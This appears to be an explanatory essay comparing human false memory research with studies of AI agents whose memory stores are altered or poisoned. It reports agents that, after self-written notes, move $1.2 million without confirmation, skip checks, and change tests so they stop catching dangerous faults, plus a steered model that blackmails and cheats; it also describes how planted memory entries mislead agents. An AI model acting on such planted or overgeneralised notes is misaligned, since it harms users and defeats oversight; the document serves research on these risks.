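Missing a night's sleep raised the share of students who signed at the first request by 32 percentage points. Among rested students, the slight added pressure of a second request raised the share who signed by 21 points, about two-thirds as large an effect.

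Students who signed were more likely than those who refused to say they were very sleepy, but they felt neither better nor worse, so mood does not seem to explain the effect. Sleep loss also had a larger effect on students who had given quick, wrong answers to logic puzzles a week earlier. Frenda and colleagues think tired people find it harder to foresee consequences and hold back an impulse. They did not test whether the students believed the statement, and students may have thought little depended on signing it. *How sleep and fatigue shape statements in evidence* calls the experimental evidence in this area preliminary.

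*Mechanisms of Self-Regulatory Decline in Accusatorial Interrogations* describes a broader theory, that resisting an interrogator uses up a limited supply of self-control. The evidence for this theory is weaker than the evidence for the sleep findings. When 23 laboratories repeated a standard test of it in 2016, they found almost no effect.

*Sleep deprivation increases formation of false memory* (Lo, Chong and colleagues, 2016) found that young adults accepted more misinformation after a night without sleep, as did adults and adolescents after a week with only five hours in bed each night.

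An earlier experiment by Steven Frenda and others, published in 2014, suggests one reason. Participants saw an event, read a misleading account of it and took a memory test. Those who had stayed up all night before all three steps accepted more of the false details than rested people did. Those who saw the event the evening before their sleepless night did not. If tired people take in less of an event, they remember fewer true details that could contradict the false account. An agent can have the same gap without being tired if it fails to record a detail in its notes.

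### MKUltra and psychic driving

The CIA wanted techniques that would work reliably on unwilling people. Its MKUltra programme, which began in 1953, funded research on LSD and other drugs, hypnosis, electric shocks and isolation. Some of the subjects did not know they were taking part.

From 1957 the programme funded work by Ewen Cameron, a psychiatrist who ran the Allan Memorial Institute at McGill. The money came through a front organisation headed by Harold Wolff, who had co-written the 1956 report that traced Chinese interrogation to ordinary police methods. Cameron was already trying to treat mental illness by breaking down patients' habits of thought and replacing them. In the first stage, "depatterning", he used weeks of drugged sleep and repeated electric shocks, until some patients no longer knew where they were. In the second, "psychic driving", he played them a recorded message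 on repeat for up to 16 hours a day, sometimes for weeks. The early messages criticised the patient, and later ones described how the patient should behave.

Cameron succeeded in destroying memories. In a follow-up published in 1967, 60% of the former patients who answered a questionnaire still could not remember periods of six months to ten years before their treatment. But Cameron never showed that the recordings had given patients lasting new beliefs, which would have required comparing them with patients who had the same shocks, drugs and sleep but no messages. If repetition alone could convert people, the effect should have been obvious in his patients, who heard their messages far more often than anyone in the repetition experiments heard a false detail.

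Sidney Gottlieb, who ran MKUltra, concluded by 1972 that its drugs and techniques were too unpredictable to be useful in operations. The CIA destroyed most of the programme's files the following year, so evidence of a secret success could have been lost, but Gottlieb would have had little reason to dismiss a technique that worked in an internal memo.

### Changing a memory in tissue

Experiments on animals can show how a memory changes in the brain, which neither the CIA nor the police could observe. For much of the twentieth century, most researchers thought that a memory became stable within hours or days of forming. In 2000, Karim Nader, Glenn Schafe and Joseph LeDoux showed that recalling a memory could make it unstable again. They taught rats to fear a tone by pairing it with a shock. A day later they played the tone once, then injected the amygdala, a brain region involved in fear,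 with a drug that blocks the production of new proteins. The next day, these rats feared the tone much less. The drug did not reduce fear in rats that had not heard the tone again before the injection.

The explanation is that recalling a memory briefly makes it changeable, and the brain needs new proteins to store it again, a process called reconsolidation. An interview might alter a memory this way, since the witness recalls the event just before hearing a false detail. Attempts to use reconsolidation to change people's memories have had mixed results. The failures are hard to interpret, because researchers can always suppose that the reminder did not make the memory changeable.

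In 2013, Steve Ramirez, Xu Liu and colleagues went further and gave mice a false memory by controlling brain cells directly:

1. The mice explored a safe box. The researchers had altered the animals' genes so that cells active at the time, in part of the hippocampus, became sensitive to light.
2. The next day, in a different box, the researchers used light to switch those cells back on while giving the mice shocks to the feet.
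3. When the mice returned to the first box, they froze in fear, although nothing bad had ever happened to them there.

The mice did not freeze in the same way in an unfamiliar third box, so the shocks had not just made them afraid of everything. Freezing shows that they associated the first box with danger, but not whether they experienced remembering a shock there.

An agent's memory store works differently from the brains of the rats and the mice. Reading the note about 12 March does not make it changeable, because the file stays the same until something writes to it. But if the software has the agent summarise its notes after each use, every reading leads to a rewrite, which can introduce errors.

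### What does an agent have instead?

In place of fatigue, loneliness or fear, an agent has whatever habits its model picked up from people who wrote about them.

Researchers can find traces of emotion in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, but detecting an emotion there does not prove that it affects what the model writes (*Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, 2026). To test that, researchers use steering, which means adding a pattern linked to an emotion to the activations while the model runs. In *Emotions Where Art Thou* (2025), steering changed the emotional tone of text that models rewrote in several languages. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that all nine models tested responded in the expected direction, though its main figures measure changes in the activations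 themselves. Even a change in the tone of a model's writing does not show that steering makes its decisions worse.

Ordinary text can also bring out signs of distress. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) gave nine models tasks, including puzzles with no solution, and kept telling them their answers were wrong. Another model rated the frustration in each reply from 0 to 10. For the largest of Google's Gemma models, the average rose from 1.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the eighth. In one reply, it wrote, "I am clearly failing spectacularly at this problem." More than 70% of its eight-turn conversations reached 5 or higher, compared with less than 1% for models outside Google's Gemma and Gemini families.

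This looks like a person wearing down under criticism, but it depends heavily on training. Before their final training, Gemma and two rival models showed similar, fairly low levels of distress. The final training raised the level in Gemma and lowered it in the other two. When Soligo and colleagues trained Gemma on 280 pairs of calm and frustrated answers, the share of highly frustrated replies fell from 35% to 0.3%. Models may learn the habit from human writing, but developers can strengthen or nearly remove it, often without meaning to.

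In one test that resembles seeding a memory, they gave each model the beginning of a very distressed reply, as if the model had written it, and let it continue. No model consistently returned to a calm tone. Even the retrained Gemma's continuations showed high frustration 38% of the time. An agent that reads its own despairing notes from last week might respond similarly, but this is an inference, and a note in a file is easier to set aside than a half-finished sentence.

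It is less clear whether distress changes what a model does as well as how it sounds. In a 2025 experiment by Ziv Ben-Zion and colleagues, accounts of traumatic events more than doubled GPT-4's score on an anxiety questionnaire, and relaxation exercises partly reversed the increase. The questionnaire measured only what the model wrote about itself. Soligo and colleagues saw Gemini refuse to continue after repeated rejection, but noted in March 2026 that evidence was lacking that emotion representations drive broader behaviour.

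The following month, Anthropic researchers reported that strengthening a pattern linked to desperation in Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the model more likely to blackmail someone in a fictional scenario and to cheat on programming tasks. Strengthening a pattern linked to calm had the opposite effect. This is good evidence that such states can affect a model's choices, but the researchers produced them by directly altering the model's activations, which a seeded note cannot do.

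None of these experiments tested suggestibility. A test could use four groups, as Gibby and Adams did with people. An experimenter could reject the bookkeeping agent's work on some other task eight times in some sessions and accept it in others, then give the agent a false detail about the ledger in half the sessions of each kind. If distress makes the agent more suggestible, the false detail should have a larger effect in the sessions with rejections. The rejections couldn't concern bookkeeping, because an agent told eight times that its bookkeeping is wrong has a sensible reason to trust its reading of the ledger less.

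## Do AI agents confuse suggested details with real ones?

An agent can take in a false detail without distress, though distress may prove to matter. The misinformation experiments are easy to repeat with text. An experimenter changes a detail in the record from which an agent writes its memories, then later asks the agent about that detail.

### Wrong details in the transcript

Zou ran such an experiment in November 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. On each of ten simulated days, the agent went through about 100,000 words of conversation between a user and an assistant. Each night it used the day's transcript to rewrite its notes within a size limit, and the next morning it had only those notes. After the tenth night it answered 84 questions about what the user had said.

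Before each rewrite, Zou altered up to 40% of the messages. In some runs, the altered messages contained plausible wrong details, such as cherries instead of peaches, or came from an earlier day. In other runs, they contained text from *Moby-Dick*. The table shows average recall across three sets of conversations.

| Messages altered | Recall with wrong details | Recall with random text |
|---|---|---|
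| None | 76% | 76% |
| 5% | 76% | 78% |
| 10% | 71% | 77% |
| 20% | 69% | 70% |
| 40% | 60% | 76% |

Results differed by about five points from one set of conversations to another, so only the fall from 76% to 60% stands out clearly.

The two kinds of alteration had such different effects because of how the agent stores text. It reads the day's transcript before it writes its notes, and a paragraph about whaling looks out of place in a chat about a wedding. With *Moby-Dick* in 40% of the messages, the agent's notes in one run contained 112 remarks about corrupted content and nothing from the novel, although its instructions never mentioned corruption. With wrong details in the same share of messages, the notes contained one such remark. A wrong date looks like any other date, and once the agent has written it down and the transcript is gone, nothing in the notes shows that it was changed.

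Some answers appeared in several messages, only some of which Zou altered. These cases are the closest match to the human experiments, because the agent read both versions. It answered 40% of 67 such questions correctly, compared with 75% when the transcripts were unaltered and 79% when the altered copies were random text. The agent often read the right detail but saved the wrong one. By a rough calculation, questions of this kind account for more than half of the total drop in accuracy from wrong details.

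Part of this may be because the agent was following instructions. Zou's instructions for the nightly rewrite told it to keep the newer version when something changed, which favored the wrong detail when it came second. Wiechert and colleagues tested people with the misleading version first, and testing the agent in that order would show how much the instruction contributed.

A warning just before the test can help people who still remember the right detail, but it can't help an agent whose notes contain only the wrong one.

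### Words that were never on the list

Zou's agent never "remembered" a related word that was missing from a list (the DRM error). Zou's explanation is that the agent cannot read back a word nobody wrote down, but this works only if the notes keep the list itself. If the agent had written only "fifteen words about sleep", it would later have had to guess whether "sleep" was one of them, and could sensibly have guessed yes. The agent probably did keep the words, since it could recall 93 to 100% of another list in order. A tighter size limit on the notes might produce the error, but Zou did not test one.

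GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, did make the error occasionally. In *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025) gave it 120 words from eight of the original lists and then asked about test words one at a time. It recognised every word it had studied, even when it did some arithmetic before the test. It also accepted 11.4% of the missing related words, compared with 5.3% of other words not on the lists.

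This only faintly resembles the human effect, though Cao and colleagues describe it as highly consistent. With eight missing words, an error rate of 11.4% is about one mistake per test, and the rate for related words was only six percentage points higher than for the others. People accept the missing words about as often as the ones they studied.

A second set of tests, from *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs* (de Langis, Park and colleagues, 2025), covered six open models, whose weights anyone can download. The researchers showed each model 12 lists and repeated the test with 30 variations of the prompt. In the table, the number after each open model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

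| Model | Accepted the missing related word | Accepted other unseen words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 11% | 5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 20% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7% | 0% |
| Qwen2 7B | 32% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1% | 0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2 72B | 0% | 0% |

People given the same lists accepted the missing words 70% of the time. Only the smaller Gemma showed anything like this pattern, making errors on related words but none on unrelated ones. The smaller Qwen was equally inaccurate whether or not a word was related to the list. The larger open models made almost no errors, but size can't fully explain this, because the two small open models that Cao and colleagues tested also rejected every missing word.

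Fuzzy-trace theory suggests why models do so well. People rely on the gist of a list as their memory of the exact words fades, but a model doesn't have to while the list is in its context window, because the exact words are still there.

A model may also reject "sleep" because it recognises the experiment and identifies "sleep" as the trick. The original lists are famous, and in Zou's trial runs Claude could name their missing words. Zou therefore built new lists from data on which words people associate with each other. Zou's result avoids this problem, but the others may not.

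### Familiar parts in the wrong combination

Models make a different mistake much more readily. In another experiment, Cao and colleagues invented names for objects and places and gave a model 980 pairs to study, each putting one object in one place. Some objects and places appeared in only one pair, and others in as many as 20. The model then judged the real pairs along with false ones that recombined the same objects and places.

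The model accepted at least 97% of the real pairs whose parts had appeared once, and slightly more of those whose parts had appeared 20 times. But it also accepted 17% of the false pairs whose parts had appeared once, and 53% of those whose parts had appeared 20 times. It made more errors as the conversation got longer, accepting 13% of the false pairs early in the test and 65% by the end.

Zou's explanation for the DRM result therefore needs qualifying, because a model can report a fact that nobody wrote down if the parts of that fact appear throughout its context. The same few suppliers and amounts would recur every month in the bookkeeping agent's records, so the agent might confirm a payment to a real supplier for an amount that the charity had only ever paid to someone else. This is an inference from results with invented objects and places, and Zou's agent had almost no trouble with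 a small version of the task.

### Whose words were they?

Seeding a memory means presenting an experimenter's words to an agent as its own, so it matters whether models can tell the two apart. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) adapted a source-monitoring task from human research and tested six open models from the Gemma and Llama families. The model was either given a pair of words and had to copy the second, or given only the first word and had to make up the second. It then had to say whether the second word had been supplied or was its own.

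| When the researchers asked | Correct for own words | Correct for supplied words |
|---|---|---|
| Straight after each pair | 100% | From about chance to 100%, depending on the model |
| After 10 or 20 pairs | 38% | 76% |
| After 10 or 20 pairs, with feedback throughout | 57% | 57% |

The perfect score means little because the model had just produced the word. Many of the early errors on supplied words were copying errors. The model had replaced the supplied word with one of its own, so "my own" was in a sense correct.

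After the delay, most of the models could barely tell supplied words from their own, and they tended to default to "supplied". A model that always gave that answer would score 100% on supplied words and 0% on its own. One version of Gemma came close, getting every one of its own words wrong in 376 of 400 conversations without feedback. Feedback seems to have changed which answer the models favoured but not their overall accuracy, which averaged about 57% across both kinds of word with or without it. Llama 3.3 70B was the exception and could tell the two kinds apart fairly well.

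Like the models, people more often mistake a word they imagined for one they saw than the reverse, when the materials are closely related. The usual explanation is that a related word comes to mind so easily that people remember little of the effort of thinking of it. This doesn't fit the models, because the closeness of the two words had almost no effect on their accuracy. The models may instead have been guessing. Ranjan and colleagues left the software's limit on context length at its default, so the early pairs may have dropped out of the context window in longer conversations.

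The opposite mistake, in which a model attributes someone else's words to itself, matters more for seeding. After a delay without feedback, the models did this with about 24% of supplied words, but they failed to identify 62% of their own words as theirs. These results may not mean that agents would doubt seeded memories, because a conversation marks who wrote each turn and a notes file usually does not. The bookkeeping agent can judge the source of the entry about 12 March only by its wording and format, and both make it look like the agent's own. Ranjan and colleagues did not test whether a model can spot a note that someone else wrote in the model's voice.

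### When the notes contradict what the model knows

Neither Zou's questions nor the word lists gave a model any outside knowledge to check its memory against. Sakib and Das (2026), in *Memory as an Attack Surface in LLM Agents*, studied a case where the model did have such knowledge. Their agent answered multiple-choice questions on machine learning, cybersecurity and networking. Beforehand, Sakib and Das planted false information in its memory, of the kind "The capital of Australia is Sydney", without changing the questions.

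The false entries changed 7.8% of 1,064 answers, but the rate varied widely between models. Based on the published percentages, each model answered 266 questions, and the false entries changed one of GPT-5.4 mini's answers, five of GPT-4o mini's, 20 of Gemma 2 9B's and 57 of Phi-3 14B's.

False entries probably work partly because a model is unsure of the answer. Phi-3 changed its answers most often in cybersecurity, where it had initially answered only 60% of the questions correctly. Uncertainty can't be the whole explanation, though, because Phi-3 and Gemma both started at about 95% accuracy in machine learning, and Phi-3 changed 17% of its answers there while Gemma changed 5%. Models also seem to differ in how much their notes influence their answers.

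The measure is also crude. Sakib and Das counted every changed answer, whether or not it moved towards the false entry. A weaker model may change some answers between runs even when its memory stays the same. Asking each question twice with the same clean memory would show how often this happens.

GPT-5.4 mini changed only one answer, but it might still accept seeded memories. It could use its training to reject a false claim about networking, but not to check the entry about 12 March.

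### When everyone seems to agree

An agent can also judge a claim by how other people respond to it. In *Mind Your HEARTBEAT!*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5 read forum posts that gave bad advice, such as recommending a software version with a known security hole. The comments below a post either all endorsed the advice or included at least one that expressed doubt. Later in the same session, a user asked the agent for a recommendation on the subject.

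Unanimous comments were the strongest influence on whether agents repeated the bad advice. A single doubting comment made agents much less likely to repeat it, even when a forum moderator had written the post. When the comments were unanimous, even an ordinary user's post misled many agents. Agreement mattered most for invented academic papers, which agents were much less likely to cite if one comment raised a doubt.

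The doubting comment both reduced the number of supporters and gave the agent a reason to be suspicious, much as a warning does for people. The result therefore may not contradict the human results, in which three witnesses misled people no more than one witness who repeated himself. Replacing the doubting comment with an unrelated one, such as a remark about the weather, would show whether agents respond to the agreement itself.

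These results concern content that was still in the session. When Zhang and colleagues then tested what agents saved to long-term memory, every post had unanimous comments, so the experiment can't show whether agreement made an agent more likely to save the advice.

### Going along or believing?

In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to distinguish compliance from belief in models. They placed a false fact in the instructions a model receives before the user's request, for instance that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas. Then they gave the model tasks that depended on the fact, such as planning a trip to Canada's capital. They counted the model as believing the fact only if it acted on it and never named the prompt as the source, either in its answer or in its written reasoning.

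By this standard, an unmodified Qwen3-8B believed almost none of the facts in the main tests. It sometimes went along with them, but it nearly always named the prompt as their source. In a smaller test with 80 facts, it went along in 30% of its responses and named the prompt in about three quarters of those. In the rest, 8% of all responses, it went along without naming the prompt.

They also looked inside the model with a Jacobian lens, a tool that translates activations in a model's middle layers into the words they point towards. In the unmodified model, words such as "false" and "wrong" came up much more often when the prompt contained a false fact than when it contained no fact. The unmodified model rarely wrote answers that treated the fact as true, so for this test it processed answers written by a different, specially trained model. It might therefore have been reacting to those answers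 rather than to the fact, but readings taken from the prompt alone gave similar results. The model does seem to represent the fact as false, so when it goes along with the fact anyway, this looks more like compliance than a change of belief.

Changing this took a great deal of training. Sutradhar and Roger trained the model on documents about thousands of invented facts, with each document headed by the fact it assumed. With 10,000 facts, the model acted on new false facts without mentioning the prompt in 86% of simple tests, up from 9%. In trained models, the lens no longer picked up signs of falsehood. A larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, learned to follow the facts about 90% of the time, but it did so without citing the prompt in no more than 20% of cases.

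None of this shows that a model would disbelieve a seeded memory. When a model attributes a false claim about Canada's capital to its prompt, it probably does so because the claim conflicts with information it already has. It has no such information about 12 March. If the bookkeeping agent says "according to my notes", it is doing what an honest person does when asked about a day they have forgotten, and people generally believe their diaries.

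The nearest cases in the study were invented events dated after the model's training ended. Even the trained models tended to attribute these events to the prompt, though they had no knowledge that contradicted them. A model that names the source of a claim has therefore kept track of where it came from, but may still accept it. The lens is also less useful here, because a model with no information about an event has no basis for registering it as false.

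Sutradhar and Roger make no claim about whether a model believes facts about its own situation, because behaviour alone can't show whether it believes them or is just going along with them. They also found that small models, without special training, often acted as if they believed ordinary descriptions of their situation in the prompt. That may be enough for a researcher studying how seeded memories affect an agent's behaviour. A researcher making claims about what the agent believes needs evidence such as the later invoice for the project that the director had supposedly ended.

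### Looking past the answer

A memory can also affect a model without changing its answer. Tran and colleagues use "false memory" to mean experience that an agent applies where it no longer fits. They found that the agent's answers often don't reveal this problem. Their test, published in September 2026, instead examines the model's activations just before it answers.

The memory *M* consists of *N* solved questions. The test asks how the model's internal state would shift if it met a changed situation with the same memory:

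shift = average over *i* of [*h*(*M* without *i*, *q*′) − *h*(*M* without *i*, *q*ᵢ)]

Here *h* is the internal state, *q*ᵢ is the question removed from the memory, and *q*′ is a question from the changed situation. The first term shows the model's state when circumstances differ, and the second shows its normal state on the kind of question it remembers.

Whether a change in the model's state is a bad sign depends on whether the model should adapt. Suppose an agent's memory is full of mathematics, where "X" is an unknown quantity, and a user asks about X, the social network. The state should change, and if it doesn't, the agent is misapplying its memory. But when a skill should carry over to a new context, a large change is the warning sign. Given one sound memory and one false one, the method picked out the false one between 76% and 97% of the time, depending on the kind of problem, compared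 with 50% for guessing.

An experimenter could adapt this to the bookkeeping agent by filling its memory with cases where it did not report errors because a particular director preferred not to know. The changed question would come from a treasurer who has asked to hear about every error. If the agent's internal state hardly changed, the old habit might be carrying over, even if the agent reported the error this time.

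The experimenter would need access to the model's activations, which developers of closed models such as Claude do not give to outsiders. The test would also have to work on a single story about something that never happened, such as the entry about 12 March, whereas Tran and colleagues used sets of solved questions.

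## How do dose and duration work in an agent with memory?

The entry about 12 March is one note, but an experimenter could plant five or fifty like it. In studies of people, experimenters rarely mentioned a false detail more than three times. They can also restore an agent's original memory after each test and repeat the test at another dose, which is impossible with a human volunteer.

### How many entries does it take?

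Dabas and colleagues tested whether memories of a user's private habits affect an agent's unrelated professional work. In one scenario, the memory store described a user who skims novels, and the agent had to merge a large product catalogue. The risk was that it would choose the "quick" check over the "comprehensive" one. The 105 scenarios covered five traits, such as impatience and thrift, and seven fields, including healthcare and finance. For each scenario, the researchers listed the settings that mattered for safety, security, performance or regulation, and counted how many the agent set to a worse value with memories than without them.

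Across eight models, 38% to 83% of these settings got worse with the biased memories, compared with 5% to 12% with neutral ones. These are worst-case figures. When the researchers swapped the memories between scenarios so that they shared no telling words with the task, the gap between biased and neutral memories shrank by 15% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and by 59% for GPT-5.4.

In the dose test, biased entries replaced neutral ones in the 21 scenarios about impatience, while the total number of entries stayed the same. With no biased entries, 7% of Gemini's settings got worse. That rose to 88% when a quarter of the entries were biased, almost as high as the 89% when all of them were. GPT-5.4 also started at 7%, but it rose gradually and reached only 31%. GPT-5.4's curve is only a rough guide, because its rate on the same scenarios was 48% in the main test.

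The lowest share that Dabas and colleagues tried, a quarter, is also not very small. In the main test each store held five or six memories, so a quarter would be one or two, but in a store of 200 notes it would be 50. One seeded entry among the bookkeeping agent's 20 notes is a dose of only 5%. We also can't tell from their test whether the share or the number of seeded entries matters, because both rose together. An experimenter could separate the two by comparing stores with one seeded entry out of four, five out of 20, and one out of 20.

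### A formula for the dose curve

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, fitted a curve to the effect of examples in a model's context window. They showed models up to 128 exchanges in which an assistant had answered yes-or-no questions as a person with some trait would, such as narcissism or psychopathy. They then measured how likely the model was to answer a new question the same way. Without steering, their formula is:

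log odds = *b* + γ*N*^(1−α)

The log odds are the natural logarithm of the chance that the model gives the matching answer divided by the chance that it does not, so log odds of zero mean a 50% chance. *N* is the number of examples, and *b* is the log odds before any examples, which is negative if the model would normally avoid the answer. γ is the strength of the evidence in the first example, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the effect of further examples shrinks.

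Suppose *b* is −4, γ is 1 and α is 0.5, which are invented numbers. The log odds are then −4 plus the square root of *N*.

| Examples | Log odds | Chance of the matching answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 2% |
| 1 | −3 | 5% |
| 4 | −2 | 12% |
| 9 | −1 | 27% |
| 16 | 0 | 50% |
| 25 | 1 | 73% |
| 64 | 4 | 98% |

The chance rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. Setting the log odds to zero gives the number of examples at which the behaviour becomes more likely than not:

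*N** = (−*b*/γ)^(1/(1−α))

Here the model needs 4², or 16, examples. If *b* were −8, it would need 64, so a model whose starting log odds were twice as negative would need four times as many examples.

For Llama 3.1 8B, the formula's predictions correlated at 0.98 with data held out of the fitting. But that data came from other steering strengths, not from longer lists of examples, so the result doesn't show that the formula can predict the effect of a dose larger than any tested. The formula fitted the results from a 70-billion-parameter model equally well, but that model took on the traits after only a few examples.

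If seeded memories follow a similar curve, a weak effect at a low dose is poor evidence that an agent will resist a higher dose. In the invented case, an experimenter who stopped at four examples would see a chance of only 12%, while 25 examples would have given 73%. Applying the curve to seeded memories is an inference, because Bigelow and colleagues used long runs of consistent answers in the assistant's own turns, whereas a memory store mostly holds notes on other subjects.

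The formula can also produce a curve more like the one for people, in which the first mention of a false detail has most of the effect. If *b* is 0 and the other numbers stay the same, one example raises the chance from 50% to 73%, and the next three add only 15 points. The curve's shape depends on the chance before any examples. A first seeded note might therefore change a model's view of an unfamiliar supplier much more than its honesty, which training has made harder to change.

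### Long arguments and long books

Dose can also mean the length of a discussion or text. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models for their views before and after they discussed or read something. In the persuasion test, another model argued for ten rounds against the model's position on a moral dilemma or on whether to answer a risky request. In the reading test, models read political books and then answered survey questions on subjects such as gun control. The researchers also measured behaviour by asking what the model would do or having it choose a tool that implied a position.

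| Share of positions that changed | Persuasion: stated | Persuasion: behaviour | Reading: stated | Reading: behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 73% | 43% | 14% | 10% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 27% | 38% | 18% | 18% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24% | 19% | 7% | 16% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 38% | 25% | 12% | 9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13% | 26% |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27% | 23% |

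Newer models have since replaced all six. The percentages also include any answers that would have changed on a second asking anyway.

Geng and colleagues repeated the measurements on GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet after two to ten rounds of persuasion. The models' stated beliefs changed early and then levelled off, while their behaviour kept changing as the conversation got longer. Stopping after two rounds would therefore give a fair estimate of the models' final stated beliefs but underestimate the change in their behaviour.

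The reading test compared passages of 5,000, 20,000 and 80,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Longer reading generally produced larger shifts with conservative books, while with progressive books a model usually shifted early or not at all. This difference may come from where the models began and not from the books, since their answers were mostly progressive at the start and conservative books had more room to change them.

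Geng and colleagues then tried to find which sentences changed the model's answers. In the conservative texts, they blanked out up to 200 sentences closest in meaning to the survey topic, but Grok 4 changed its answer in 83% to 90% of cases, about as often as with the full text. This small test, of six texts and ten topics, suggests that the general slant of a long text can matter more than its relevant facts. If memory works the same way, an experimenter could shift an agent's views with many entries that share a slant, even if no single entry looks important.

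### Notes that grow beyond the instruction

The seeded entries so far came from an experimenter, but the agents that Liang and colleagues tested wrote their own notes, including the ones about users who did not want to confirm file clean-ups.

A model rated the stakes of the tasks from one to ten, giving the 20 clean-up chores a median of 2 and the later tasks a median of 9. In one of the later tasks, a user asked the agent to apply a payment set-up that would send about $1.2 million to an unverified account. Claude Sonnet 4.6 questioned the account in all ten attempts without memory, but sent the money in all ten when its memory contained a note from one of the chores.

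Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 acted unsafely in 35% to 81% of episodes. Notes had less effect on the other models. The table averages results across the everyday and coding tasks in which the agent should have asked the user before acting.

| Unsafe actions | No memory | Full transcript of the chore | Agent's own note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1% | 33% | 80% |
| Opus 4.7 | 1% | 17% | 54% |
| Sonnet 5 | 8% | 11% | 39% |
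| Opus 4.8 | 1% | 16% | 16% |
| Fable 5 | 1% | 2% | 5% |

Liang and colleagues distinguish two ways this can go wrong. One is that an agent can overgeneralise when it writes a note. When a user said "no need to check with me" about one deletion, Sonnet 4.6 wrote that the user "does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions". On a five-level scale from permission for one action to permission for almost anything, 93% of 599 notes were broader than the instruction, by about two levels on average.

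An agent can also overgeneralise when it reads its memory. For example, the bookkeeping agent might read an accurate note saying only that the treasurer wanted no questions about deleting old drafts, and then pay an invoice without asking. This happens with transcripts, which record exactly what the user said and still made unsafe actions more common. Narrow wording helped only a little, as the narrower notes led to unsafe actions 79% of the time, compared with 86% for the broadest. Inspecting an agent's notes therefore can't replace testing what it does with them.

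The effect extended beyond permissions. After users asked for kindness at a painful time, Sonnet 4.6 preferred the user's own poem to a better one in 55% of pairs, up from 21%. After users complained that soft feedback had hurt them, Opus 4.7 found flaws in about 60% of sound arguments, up from 1%.

### Does more experience strengthen the effect?

Another experiment varied the number of earlier sessions. In each session, the agent correctly updated an out-of-date software test and revised its note. After these sessions, it faced a case where the test was right and the code had a dangerous fault, such as giving unknown users administrator rights. The table shows how often the agent changed the test so that it no longer caught the fault.

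| Earlier sessions | None | 1 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 11% | 52% | 79% | 78% | 99% |
| Sonnet 5 | 3% | 54% | 81% | 82% | 80% |
| Opus 4.7 | 12% | 11% | 70% | 77% | 70% |
| Opus 4.8 | 5% | 7% | 8% | 41% | 18% |
| Fable 5 | 0% | 3% | 6% | 5% | 8% |

One session produced a large effect in both Sonnet models. Opus 4.7 showed no effect after one session and most of the effect after five, which looks more like the S-shaped curve. Opus 4.8's fall from 41% to 18% is hard to interpret because each figure after the first column comes from 600 attempts that used only six different notes, so one unusually broad or careful note could change the figure a lot.

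More sessions also did not produce more entries, because each agent kept revising a single note. The note's wording may therefore have mattered more than the number of events behind it. After ten sessions, Sonnet 5 hid 82% of the faults when it had its own note but only 1% when it had the full transcripts. The transcripts contained the same ten repairs but not the general rule that the agent had drawn from them.

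### Changed values, or an instruction taken too far?

An agent that stops asking before risky actions may care about safety as much as before and be doing what it thinks this user wants. The note about confirmation came from a real request, which gives the agent some reason to ask fewer questions. On this view, the agent's aims haven't changed, but it has misjudged how far the request extends.

The same models became too gentle after requests for kindness and too harsh after requests for rigour. Deference to different users explains this more easily than two opposite changes in values. Dabas and colleagues found similar evidence inside Llama 3.3 70B. Memories of a user's impatience or thrift moved the model's activations in the same direction as an explicit instruction to be hasty or cheap. When the researchers pushed the activations back, the model went back to the correct setting in 49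 of 66 cases.

Other results are harder to explain as obedience. When users wanted fewer questions, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 often also skipped checks they could run without the user, though the users hadn't told them to. Nobody had asked the agents to hide faults in the code, either. And when Dabas and colleagues told GPT-5.4 to ignore irrelevant memories, the share of worsened settings fell only from 50% to 33%.

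Most of this evidence is still better described as the agent over-applying an instruction than as a change in its values, because over-applying a rule could explain every result. A change in values should show up where no such rule could apply. An experimenter could give the agent a note about the treasurer's dislike of questions, then have a newly appointed director open the next session. If the agent still acted without asking, it would no longer be following the treasurer's wishes. The experimenter could then check whether the agent had also become less willing to admit its own mistakes, which the note doesn't cover.

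The entry about 12 March is a better starting point for such a test than a note about confirmation, because it describes an event without stating a rule. An agent that kept quiet about the double payment would have had to draw the lesson itself, but it might have concluded only that this director dislikes bad news. The moral dilemmas that Geng and colleagues used come closer to testing values, but a model that changes its answer after ten rounds of argument may just be giving in.

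The charity loses the same money in either case, but the remedies differ. If the agent is applying an instruction too broadly, recording who gave it, when and for what task might help. Such a record would do little for an agent whose values had changed.

### Does a stored entry fade?

False memories in people usually weaken over months, but an entry in an agent's memory loses its effect only if something edits it, displaces it or stops it from loading.

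Designers can add forgetting. Lam, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, a conceptual paper, describe a formula that gives each entry a weight:

weight = exp(−(*t*/η)^κ)

Here *t* is the time since the agent last retrieved the entry, η sets the timescale and κ sets the shape of the curve. If η is 30 days and κ is 1, the weight is 61% after 15 days, 37% after 30 and 14% after 60. If κ is 2, the weights at those times are 78%, 37% and 2%, so the weight falls more slowly at first and faster later. The system discards or archives an entry once its weight falls below a threshold.

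Because *t* restarts at each retrieval, an entry that the agent retrieves in every session never fades. A seeded note that stays relevant would outlast a true one that nobody needs, so we can't rely on time to remove bad memories.

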